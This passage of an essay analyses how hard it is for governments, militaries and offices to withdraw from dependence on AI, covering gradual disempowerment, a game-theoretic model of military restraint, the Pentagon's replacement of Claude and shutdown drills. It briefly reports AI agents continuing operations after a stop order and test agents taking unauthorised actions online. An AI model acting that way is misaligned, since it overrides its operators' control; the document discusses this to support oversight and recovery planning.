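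If Anthropic stopped selling AI a year from now, it would still have about $825 billion of these commitments left to pay, unless the contracts allowed it to exit. It would have a strong incentive to keep using the chips, since it would have to pay for them anyway. But the figure reflects the growth Anthropic expects rather than how much others depend on its models. If demand is lower than expected, the company may renegotiate or fail, and someone else could rent the hardware.

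Other firms would share the loss. Under a $63 billion deal from October, a group of banks and investors will finance chips that Anthropic leases, and the chipmaker Broadcom could have to pay up to about $43 billion if Anthropic defaults. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told Fortune that such guarantees may protect individual lenders but concentrate risk in the financial system. A government that wants to restrict AI then has to consider the effects on banks and chipmakers as well as AI companies, all of which can lobby against the restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence laws and public attitudes.

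Users can also resist a model's withdrawal, as in August 2025, when protests made OpenAI restore GPT-4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described depending on the model for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work.

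The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English on one platform, so they reveal little about typical users, but they show how few people it can take to make a company hesitate. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the same movement and found that nearly 10% concerned users' rights and the limits of a company's power to change its models. These users also objected to the way OpenAI made the change.

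OpenAI did eventually withdraw the model. It announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Some of them protested again, and some users began building their own substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The second attempt succeeded about six months after the first because OpenAI had improved the replacement and nearly everyone had moved to it. This is good evidence that people will give up one AI model for another, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether they would give up AI altogether.

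### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues take dependence to its extreme. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because nothing in these systems works without human labour and thought.
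3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Damage spreads from one system to another, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

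The argument depends mostly on step 2. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so an economy that ignored people would have had few workers and few customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and police officers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. The closest precedent the paper gives for a state without this need is a country that lives on oil revenue, where rulers depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

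Kulveit and colleagues argue that the government would not solve this problem by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them, and would have little leverage if it cut the payments.

The process could start while people still seem to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work starts to drift away from those values.

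Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the study of intelligence explosions, raised several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People would still own the companies, land and machines even if nobody earned wages, so the income from AI would go to human owners. This could make a few people enormously powerful, but it wouldn't disempower everyone. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, they could also warn leaders of states and companies who were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

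Defenders of the argument reply that legal ownership doesn't guarantee real power. Much in Britain happens in the king's name, but he decides very little of it. One reader pointed out that this example partly supports the other side, because British kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of violence, which nobody at the time could have missed. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also defended the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin, saying that even if everyone had an AI that served them perfectly, ordinary competition would still push them all to hand more over to AI.

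The two sides are closer than they seem on what matters for timing. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* also expected power to concentrate rather than slip away from everyone, but agreed that some current safeguards would be hard to regain. It makes little practical difference to most people whether they lose their influence to machines or to a few hundred owners of machines.

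Davidson's objection about time is the most important one here. Davidson argues that if the process is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can respond more effectively than they could today, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, so work on the problem can mostly wait. This is plausible if people's ability to respond grows with the problem, but in the benefits office it shrinks, because each year of waiting leaves fewer people who can train new staff.

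Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios leave out resistance. Jedlička points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, with no meaningful opposition as society slides towards catastrophe. Historically, people have interpreted what was happening to them, organised and fought back, so a trend can reverse. But Jedlička also lists lock-in among the forces that will shape the outcome, so resistance has to come early enough to matter.

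Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and better measurement. Researchers could track, for example, how many major corporate decisions AI makes or whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. The team expects limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit companies lose by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. The team also doesn't specify what level of AI influence would critically compromise people's own.

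### Permissions nobody wants to withdraw

A society that depends on AI is also more exposed to accidents. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people into the "state of vulnerability" described earlier, as organisations use AI for more important tasks and give it more access. They think solving alignment would not be enough, because an AI system with the right goals can still malfunction. They therefore think society will have to keep preventing the danger from materialising indefinitely, by giving each system only the permissions its task requires, monitoring it closely and preparing emergency plans.

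Their conclusion that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever rests on theoretical reasoning, and they don't estimate a probability. But the fallback example shows why permissions might be harder to withdraw than they appear. When the benefits office could do 90% of its work unaided, switching off a suspicious system for a week delayed 1,000 claims. Now that it can do only 30%, the same precaution delays 7,000, so managers will want much stronger evidence before they act and will take longer to respond, even though they can still switch the system off.

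Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human control is left. Handing decisions to AI is not enough by itself, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. By that standard, an office that can do 30% of its work is in serious difficulty but has not passed a final point of no return, because it can still rebuild in two and a half years if somebody pays for it and claimants can wait.

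### How long a deliberate reversal takes

Britain's removal of equipment made by China's Huawei from its 5G mobile networks gives an idea of how long withdrawing an entrenched technology can take. In July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after that year and told them to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. It expected the decision to cost up to £2 billion and, together with earlier restrictions, to delay 5G by two to three years. Shortly before the ban, a BT executive had told members of Parliament that removing the equipment within three years would cause blackouts for customers. In 2022 the government moved an interim deadline, for the central part of the networks, from January to December 2023.

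Removal was slow even though the conditions were good. The government had legal power over a small number of operators, which knew where their equipment was and could buy replacements from Ericsson and Nokia. Customers mostly didn't care who made the masts. Some AI systems would be quicker to replace, since a company can switch from one model to another without sending engineers to change equipment. But a country that wanted to stop using AI for some kind of work would need people trained to do that work, and couldn't simply buy a replacement from another supplier.

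The decision itself took even longer. BT told officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in a contract, and signed it in 2005. In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee revealed that ministers had not heard about the contract until 2006, and criticised how the government had handled the risk. Seven and a half years passed between that report and the ban on new purchases, partly because officials believed they could manage the risk by inspecting the equipment. By then Huawei had supplied much of the first 5G equipment too.

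### Refusal, and what it leaves in place

People can still say no to AI, and many did in November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten US states. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, despite the money behind the industry. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026), the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance.

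National opinion is similar. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. A government that wanted to slow AI down would therefore have voters' support.

But the ballot measures concerned new buildings, and opponents mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company that can't build in one town may build in another. A nationwide ban on new data centres could slow the growth of dependence by making computing scarcer, but even that would not bring back the benefits office's trained staff. People who think AI is moving too fast may also keep using it at work, because giving it up alone would put them at a disadvantage and change nothing for anyone else.

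Economic dependence is easier to see than a stolen file or a hidden copy of a model. Newspapers report the enrolment figures, companies publish their commitments, and any manager can switch off the AI for a day and count the unprocessed claims. Suppose the detection delay is therefore zero, and the benefits office belongs to a government that takes as long to stop the decline as Britain took to get from the committee's report to the purchase ban:

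3.4 − 0 − 7.5 = −4.1 years

The office would pass its threshold four years before the government acted, even though everyone was watching. To finish in time, the government would have to act while the office could still do most of its work without AI, when keeping spare staff would seem wasteful and the danger would still be only a prediction.

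## Military dependence

An army that gives up AI may lose a war, but mainly if its enemy keeps using AI. The risk of withdrawing therefore depends on a rival's choice, unlike in a benefits office, which would work more slowly without AI whatever other offices did. A rival's choice is also hard to observe, because armed forces have good reasons to hide both how much they rely on AI and how badly they would cope without it.

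### Restraint between two rivals

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and reliance. A state that restrains itself keeps people in charge of important military decisions and keeps staff who can work without AI. A state that relies on AI gives up both for speed. The numbers show how much each state values the outcome, with A's value first:

| | B restrains | B relies |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
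| **A relies** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back from relying on AI. But a state that holds back alone gets a payoff of 0, so a state that expects its rival to rely on AI will rely on it too. Once both do, neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to settle for a hare.

If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to A and reliance is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better only if p is above two thirds. Two governments that each see a 60% chance that the other will restrain will both choose reliance, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

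Verification changes this. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of discovering secret reliance early enough for the honest state to catch up, so that both end up with 2. Restraint against a cheating rival is then worth 2d instead of 0, and cheating on a restrained rival is worth 3 − d instead of 3. A restrains if

p > (2 − 2d) ÷ (3 − d)

With no inspections, A has to be 67% confident in B. That threshold falls to 40% if d is 50%, and to 18% if d is 80%.

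A state that hopes to win outright might value being the only one to rely on AI at 5. It would then rely on AI even if it were certain that its rival would show restraint, so trust doesn't help. Inspections can still help, because cheating is worth 5 − 3d, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once d exceeds one third.

Inspectors also have to find the cheating early enough for A to catch up. If B's secret programme gives it a decisive advantage after 24 months and A needs 12 months to catch up, discovery after 6 months leaves a margin of 24 − 6 − 12 = 6 months. Discovery after 14 months leaves a margin of −2 months, which is too late, so d is zero for A's purposes.

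If both states in this example already rely on AI, joint restraint would raise each one's payoff from 2 to 4, minus the cost of rebuilding the lost staff and procedures. They reach the point of no return once that cost exceeds 2, because both then prefer to keep relying on AI, even with perfect inspections.

### How human approval becomes a formality

The faster a military processes targets, the less time human reviewers have to check each one. In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery said that American forces were processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* also quotes him as saying a human was "still in the loop". With ten reviewers on duty at all times, each target could get about 14 minutes of review. At 10,000 targets a day,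 each would get less than a minute and a half, which is enough to check that the system's summary looks sensible but not to look for evidence against it.

Operators may defer to a machine even when it doesn't use this kind of AI. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

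Officials are pressing for more speed. Announcing a new command for autonomous warfare on September 30, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Two days earlier he had signed a memo on counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days, commanders should count delay as a risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo covers the approval of equipment and does not change the rules for using it. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, so the hurry is understandable, but officials who have to justify every refusal will probably refuse less often.

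When a system acts faster than a person can follow, a commander has to delegate authority to it in advance by setting the area, the types of target and the time limit. This is still a human decision as long as events resemble what the commander expected, but less so when the software passes tasks to other software and nobody knows which permissions still apply.

People then lose the ability to do the work themselves. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official said staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule forces them to learn to use AI but leaves them less practice in working without it. Another official described a much shallower dependence, at least on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where staff couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email.

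By the end of this process, an army could obey a rule requiring human approval in every case without the approval affecting anything. Commanders could check for this by slipping known false targets into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

### An operation that continues after the order to stop

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about defence systems, proposes a practical test for loss of operational control, which is whether people can still prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions in the time the mission allows. The clearest sign of lost control is an operation that continues after the responsible person has ordered it to stop, and nobody has to prove that the machine meant to disobey.

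In the article's example, an officer suspends an AI system's authority to redirect military shipments because its data has become unreliable. The screen confirms the order, but a software agent that the system had assigned part of the job keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

A drill would have to show that a stop order reaches every AI agent and every queued job. Records that the AI can't alter would have to confirm this, since neither the AI's own report nor a message on the screen is good evidence. Operators would then have to continue essential work without the AI. The drill should include stress, such as a failed data source or an order withdrawn halfway through a task. Developers should repeat it whenever they add a model, a tool or a permission.

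In a shutdown drill, the slowest part of the system matters more than the average. Suppose all 100 delegated jobs must stop within five minutes. If 98 stop within ten seconds and two continue for nine minutes, the system fails the drill, even though the average is about 21 seconds.

By this standard, the AI Security Institute kept control in a hacking test this summer, although agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After noticing unusual data transfers on July 28, staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The article treats missing records as a separate case, because nobody then knows whether control has failed. It argues that the military should respond by reducing the system's permissions until someone can show that those permissions are enforceable. This rule would be hard to follow in battle, where communications often fail and an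 enemy could cut them to make a force switch off its own AI.

### Seven months to replace one model

The most detailed public record of an armed force removing an AI model comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that by February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems.

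The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that already depended on them, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

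| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth set a six-month limit | 0 |
| March 6 | A Pentagon memo allows 180 days, until September 2 | 7 |
| April 2 | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days, until September 29 | 34 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| July 9 | The Air Force's research laboratory formally notifies contractors | 132 |
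| September 10 | The Pentagon's technology chief says about 90% has moved | 195 |
| October 5 | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

Much of this time went on paperwork. According to the memo dates in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the Air Force took 49 days to issue an order less than a page long. Another 49 days passed before the laboratory's notice, although some contractors had heard earlier. Contractors then had to find out where they were using Claude, which is difficult because software companies build on each other's products.

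Replacing Claude was also technically harder in some places than in others. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to the defence software company Palantir who said that swapping one model for another is simple. But Palantir had used Claude to build parts of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and finding targets, and had to rebuild them. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor's chief executive who expected certifying a replacement to take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon evidently moved faster. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, while others delayed because they expected the two sides to settle.

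Outsiders can't tell exactly when the military stopped relying on Claude. Emil Michael, the technology chief, told reporters on September 10 that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and some described it as embedded in Maven. The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, doesn't make clear whether that use was in Maven or elsewhere. The court found that Anthropic can't directly see how the military uses its models, so the company couldn't have settled the question either.

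Seven months is therefore a rough estimate of how long it takes to replace an embedded model during a war when some users delay. Civilian agencies that relied less on Claude dropped it much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Pentagon's most dependent users could apply to keep Claude past the deadline for critical missions with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

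Suppose the Pentagon had learned in February that an enemy would be able to manipulate its only classified model within three months. Replacing the model would have taken seven months, so the margin would have been 3 − 0 − 7 = −4 months. The Pentagon could have switched the model off sooner, but it would then have had no classified model at the start of a war. If a second model had already been approved and switching to it took one month, the margin would have been 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 months.

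Michael called relying on one model a mistake, and Trump told national security agencies in June to prioritize working with several AI providers, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had said in March that it expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one model, but it may also make an army more comfortable handing over more work to AI. Like the retirement of GPT-4o, the 220 days don't indicate how long it would take to give up AI altogether.

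The litigation is unresolved. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. A federal appeals court in Washington then voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, so the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

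### Limits that exist on paper

US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review some weapons before development and again before use, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

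Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered Hegseth to update the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text probably still applies. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A new definition could loosen the policy without any other change to the text.

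The memorandum also requires companies to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a system that military forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. There is a good argument for this rule, since a company shouldn't be able to switch off an army's equipment during a battle. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault would need permission to intervene, which would delay its response. The rule makes little difference for Claude, because the court found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down models it had already delivered to the military.

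Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government is known to have withdrawn the statement, but it isn't binding and includes no inspections. It also covers only the decision itself. An AI system could collect the warnings, judge how reliable they are and rank the options, and a president with a few minutes to choose would still formally be in control.

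American rules at the time went further, requiring people in the steps critical to informing the president's decision. Those rules accompanied a 2024 memorandum by Biden, which Trump has replaced with his own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that Trump's memorandum also ordered a sweeping revision of Biden's guardrails on military AI, so it is unclear whether the broader nuclear rule survives. A defence law from December 2024 still declares that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A president can't cancel that law by memorandum, but it is a statement of policy with no way to check compliance.

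A commentary from Fudan University concluded from the Anthropic dispute that the US government would not accept suppliers with red lines of their own. A Chinese planner who agrees will think American restraint less likely, even if the Pentagon never intends to use AI in either of the ways Anthropic refused to allow.

### Missiles and software

Rivals have reversed an arms build-up before. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in July 1991, each had more than 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads by the treaty's count. By December 2001, the United States and Russia each had fewer than 6,000. They exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, inspected each other's sites at short notice, and posted inspectors outside missile factories. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid their design. The end of the Cold War gave both sides a reason to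 make the cuts, and the inspections meant that neither had to trust the other.

The inspections eventually ended despite the treaty's success. Its successor, New START, allowed 18 inspections a year, but the two countries stopped them during the pandemic in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026.

Software is harder to inspect than missiles. The same model can summarise reports or select targets, depending on its instructions and permissions, which an operator can change after the inspectors leave. An inspector who examined the model closely enough to tell the difference might also learn how to defeat it. Inspectors also can't confirm that a state has deleted every copy.

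A state can restore military AI much faster than it can rebuild missile silos. Suppose a state secretly starts to rebuild silos it had destroyed, which takes 24 months. If inspectors notice after 3 months and the rival needs another 12 to respond, the rival is ready 24 − 3 − 12 = 9 months before the silos are finished. A state that had removed AI from its command posts could reinstall it from a stored copy in a day. With the same detection and response times, the rival would be ready about 15 months after the AI was back in use.

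Experienced staff are more like silos, because a state that lets them go needs years to replace them. Rivals could therefore inspect each other's ability to work without AI. European states have invited foreign observers to large military exercises since the 1980s. Observers could watch a headquarters carry out a stop order and then plan operations for several days without AI. They would know that the army was still able to switch off its AI, but not whether it would do so in a war.

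## Whether to act before a clear warning

Drills for a stop, foreign observers and spare staff cost money now and may never be needed. Barnett argues that governments should still not wait until the danger is plain, because they may recognise a threshold only after passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it. Nor can anyone measure whether a given system could by itself set off the development of a catastrophically dangerous one.

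Barnett therefore wants governments to build the means of restraint now, even if they never use them. They would start tracking chips, pay for monitoring devices that even a state couldn't fool, and control exports of chipmaking machines to keep production in a few places. Developers would have to report capabilities and incidents, perhaps to resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The United States and China would start exchanging information about their data centres and models. None of this would halt development. Barnett calls the costs relatively small but doesn't estimate them.

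### What an open choice is worth

The economic idea behind this advice comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody can undo the development and people will later learn more about its consequences. Preserving the land keeps both choices open. If people can learn something in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called quasi-option value or simply option value.

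Suppose a government could dam a valley and gain 1 immediately. Later, the dam is equally likely to bring a further gain of 10 or a loss of 8. Building now is worth 1 + 5 − 4 = 2. Postponing without learning anything is worth only 5 − 4 = 1, so the government should build now. But if research will reveal the outcome first, the government can wait and build only if the outcome is good, so postponing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The option value is the 4 that the chance to learn adds to the value of postponing.

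If the dam brought in 5 immediately instead of 1, building now would be worth 6, and the government should go ahead even though it couldn't reverse the decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility is a cost to weigh against the benefits and doesn't by itself rule out a project.

In the AI debate, "waiting" usually means letting development continue until there is better evidence, whereas in the dam example it means holding off construction. A government that lets developers train and publish ever stronger models while it studies the risks is doing the equivalent of building the dam while the research is still under way.

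Fisher and Hanemann also give a good reply to this, which is that people can sometimes learn what they need to know only by going ahead. An oil company can't find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast without drilling, and this strengthens the case for some development. Much of what researchers know about misbehaving agents likewise comes from building capable agents and watching them. But drilling an exploratory well is a much smaller step than developing an oil field. Similarly, researchers can still learn a great deal from existing models, which Barnett's proposed regime would let people keep using.

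### When waiting is cheaper

Whether a government should restrain AI early depends on how often a warning would come in time. Suppose early restraint costs 2 and prevents the harm. If the government waits, there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. In that case a timely warning leads to a response costing 5, and a late one leads to a loss of 100. If q is the chance that the warning comes in time (in other words, that the margin is positive), then:

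expected cost of waiting = 0.1 × (5q + 100 × (1 − q)) = 10 − 9.5q

This is less than 2 only if q is above 8 ÷ 9.5, or about 84%. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if warnings come in time more than |
|---|---|
| No change | 84% of the time |
| Danger is real with a 1% chance | 0% (always cheaper) |
| Danger is real with a 5% chance | 63% |
| Danger is real with a 20% chance | 95% |
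| Danger is real with a 50% chance | Never cheaper |
| Early restraint costs 4 | 63% |
| Early restraint costs 12 | 0% (always cheaper) |
| A late warning costs 30 | 40% |
| A late warning costs 1,000 | 98% |
| A timely response costs 1 | 81% |
| A timely response costs 10 | 89% |

The result depends mainly on the chance that the danger is real, the burden of early restraint and the size of the potential loss. The burden of a timely response hardly matters. Doubling the burden of early restraint has the same effect as halving the chance of danger. Two people who agree about how well warnings work can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance of danger at 1% and the other at 20%.

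A third option, Barnett's proposal, is to keep waiting but improve the chance of stopping in time. Suppose preparing the means of restraint costs 0.5 and raises that chance, q, from 60% to 90%. The expected cost of waiting falls from 4.3 to 0.5 + 1.45 = 1.95, slightly less than the cost of early restraint. Preparing lowers the expected cost of waiting if the chance of danger is above about 1.8%, whereas early restraint beats unprepared waiting only above about 4.7%. Someone who thinks the danger is too unlikely to justify early restraint could therefore still want governments to be able to impose restraint later. At a 1% chance of danger, however, preparing would also cost more than it saved.

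### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject this calculation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that nobody has a sound basis for a figure like 10%. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds, but there is no record of events similar to an AI catastrophe and no precise model of one. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, which the table shows is enough to change the answer from always waiting to never waiting.

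The objection is serious, but it also applies to waiting, which assumes that the danger is small or that warnings will work. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that inaction has uncertain consequences too. They look for policies that do some good, or at least no harm, if their main assumptions are wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. Three of their four groups of policies are meant to help whatever happens with AI. These include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government, building early warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI. The fourth group includes publishing open models and encouraging competition between developers. They concede that policies in this group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and prepare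 policymakers to change course. Changing course is harder for some policies than for others, since a government that changes its rules on open models can't recall those already published.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up from May 2026, compares AI with earlier threats to computer security. When worms began spreading through networks, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. People responded by paying researchers to report flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have come to rely on them.

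Resilience also avoids depending on a single barrier. If governments rely mainly on keeping powerful models in a few hands, one leak or cheaper training method can defeat the policy, and nobody will have prepared for what follows. Having few models is also a weakness, because a flaw in one affects every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, so the urgent task is to use those months to strengthen defences.

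The worked example can include this argument. If a resilience programme costs 0.5 and reduces the loss from a late warning from 100 to 40, the expected cost of waiting becomes 4.5 − 3.5q. Waiting then has a lower expected cost than early restraint if q, the chance that a warning comes in time, is above 71%, instead of 84% without the programme. Repaired hospital software and well-stocked laboratories would also help against human attackers and natural epidemics, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

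Resilience has two weaknesses. First, governments have so far done little to build it, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. It requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to cooperate, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the executive. Second, it helps only if enough of society survives to recover. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. The project, where Kokotajlo works, expects a profound jump in AI's capabilities. If it is right, defences built for today's attackers may not be enough.

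Barnett agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that developers should disclose more, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and that governments should cooperate internationally. They disagree mainly about chips and open models. Barnett wants to keep chips in fewer places so that governments can restrict training later. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chip export controls a modest measure but doubt that the controls keep people from getting dangerous capabilities.

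### Losses that people recover from

People can often recover from a loss of control, though the phrase can make any failure sound final. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people and organizations lose some control all the time, such as when someone misses a train, a company damages goods or a government loses an election. They usually recover, because a failure at one level leaves them able to pursue their goals at a higher one. For example, a delivery company whose truck skids off the road can send another truck.

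The payments company Klarna was still able to reverse a change involving AI after noticing a problem. Its AI customer service assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and Klarna reported that the assistant did the work of 700 people. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases. Klarna's chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company committed to hiring people again, much as one benefits office could hire staff from the other nine.

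Chin and colleagues also use the *Titanic* to show how a recoverable failure can become a fatal one. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have saved the passengers. System designers therefore need a way to recover at each level, in case the level below fails.

This argument is weaker support for waiting than it seems. Chin and colleagues hold that people can recover from a loss of control caused by AI only if they have systems at every relevant level to absorb failures, reset and rebuild. Someone has to put those systems in place before control is lost. Chin and colleagues also accept that a loss of control at the scale of humanity could be irreversible in extreme cases.

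Everyday failures are also easy to absorb because they mostly happen for unrelated reasons. AI makes failures more likely to share a cause. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies held 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025, so a fault in one company's model could affect thousands of organisations on the same day. Chin and colleagues suggest introducing AI gradually, keeping a fallback, and returning to the last arrangement that worked whenever the AI does worse than what it replaced.

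### Restraint that outlasts its reason

In the worked example, early restraint is a false alarm nine times out of ten. That is acceptable if each false alarm costs only 2, but some restrictions are hard to remove. In its account of option value, the OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a fishing fleet is hard to convert to another use.

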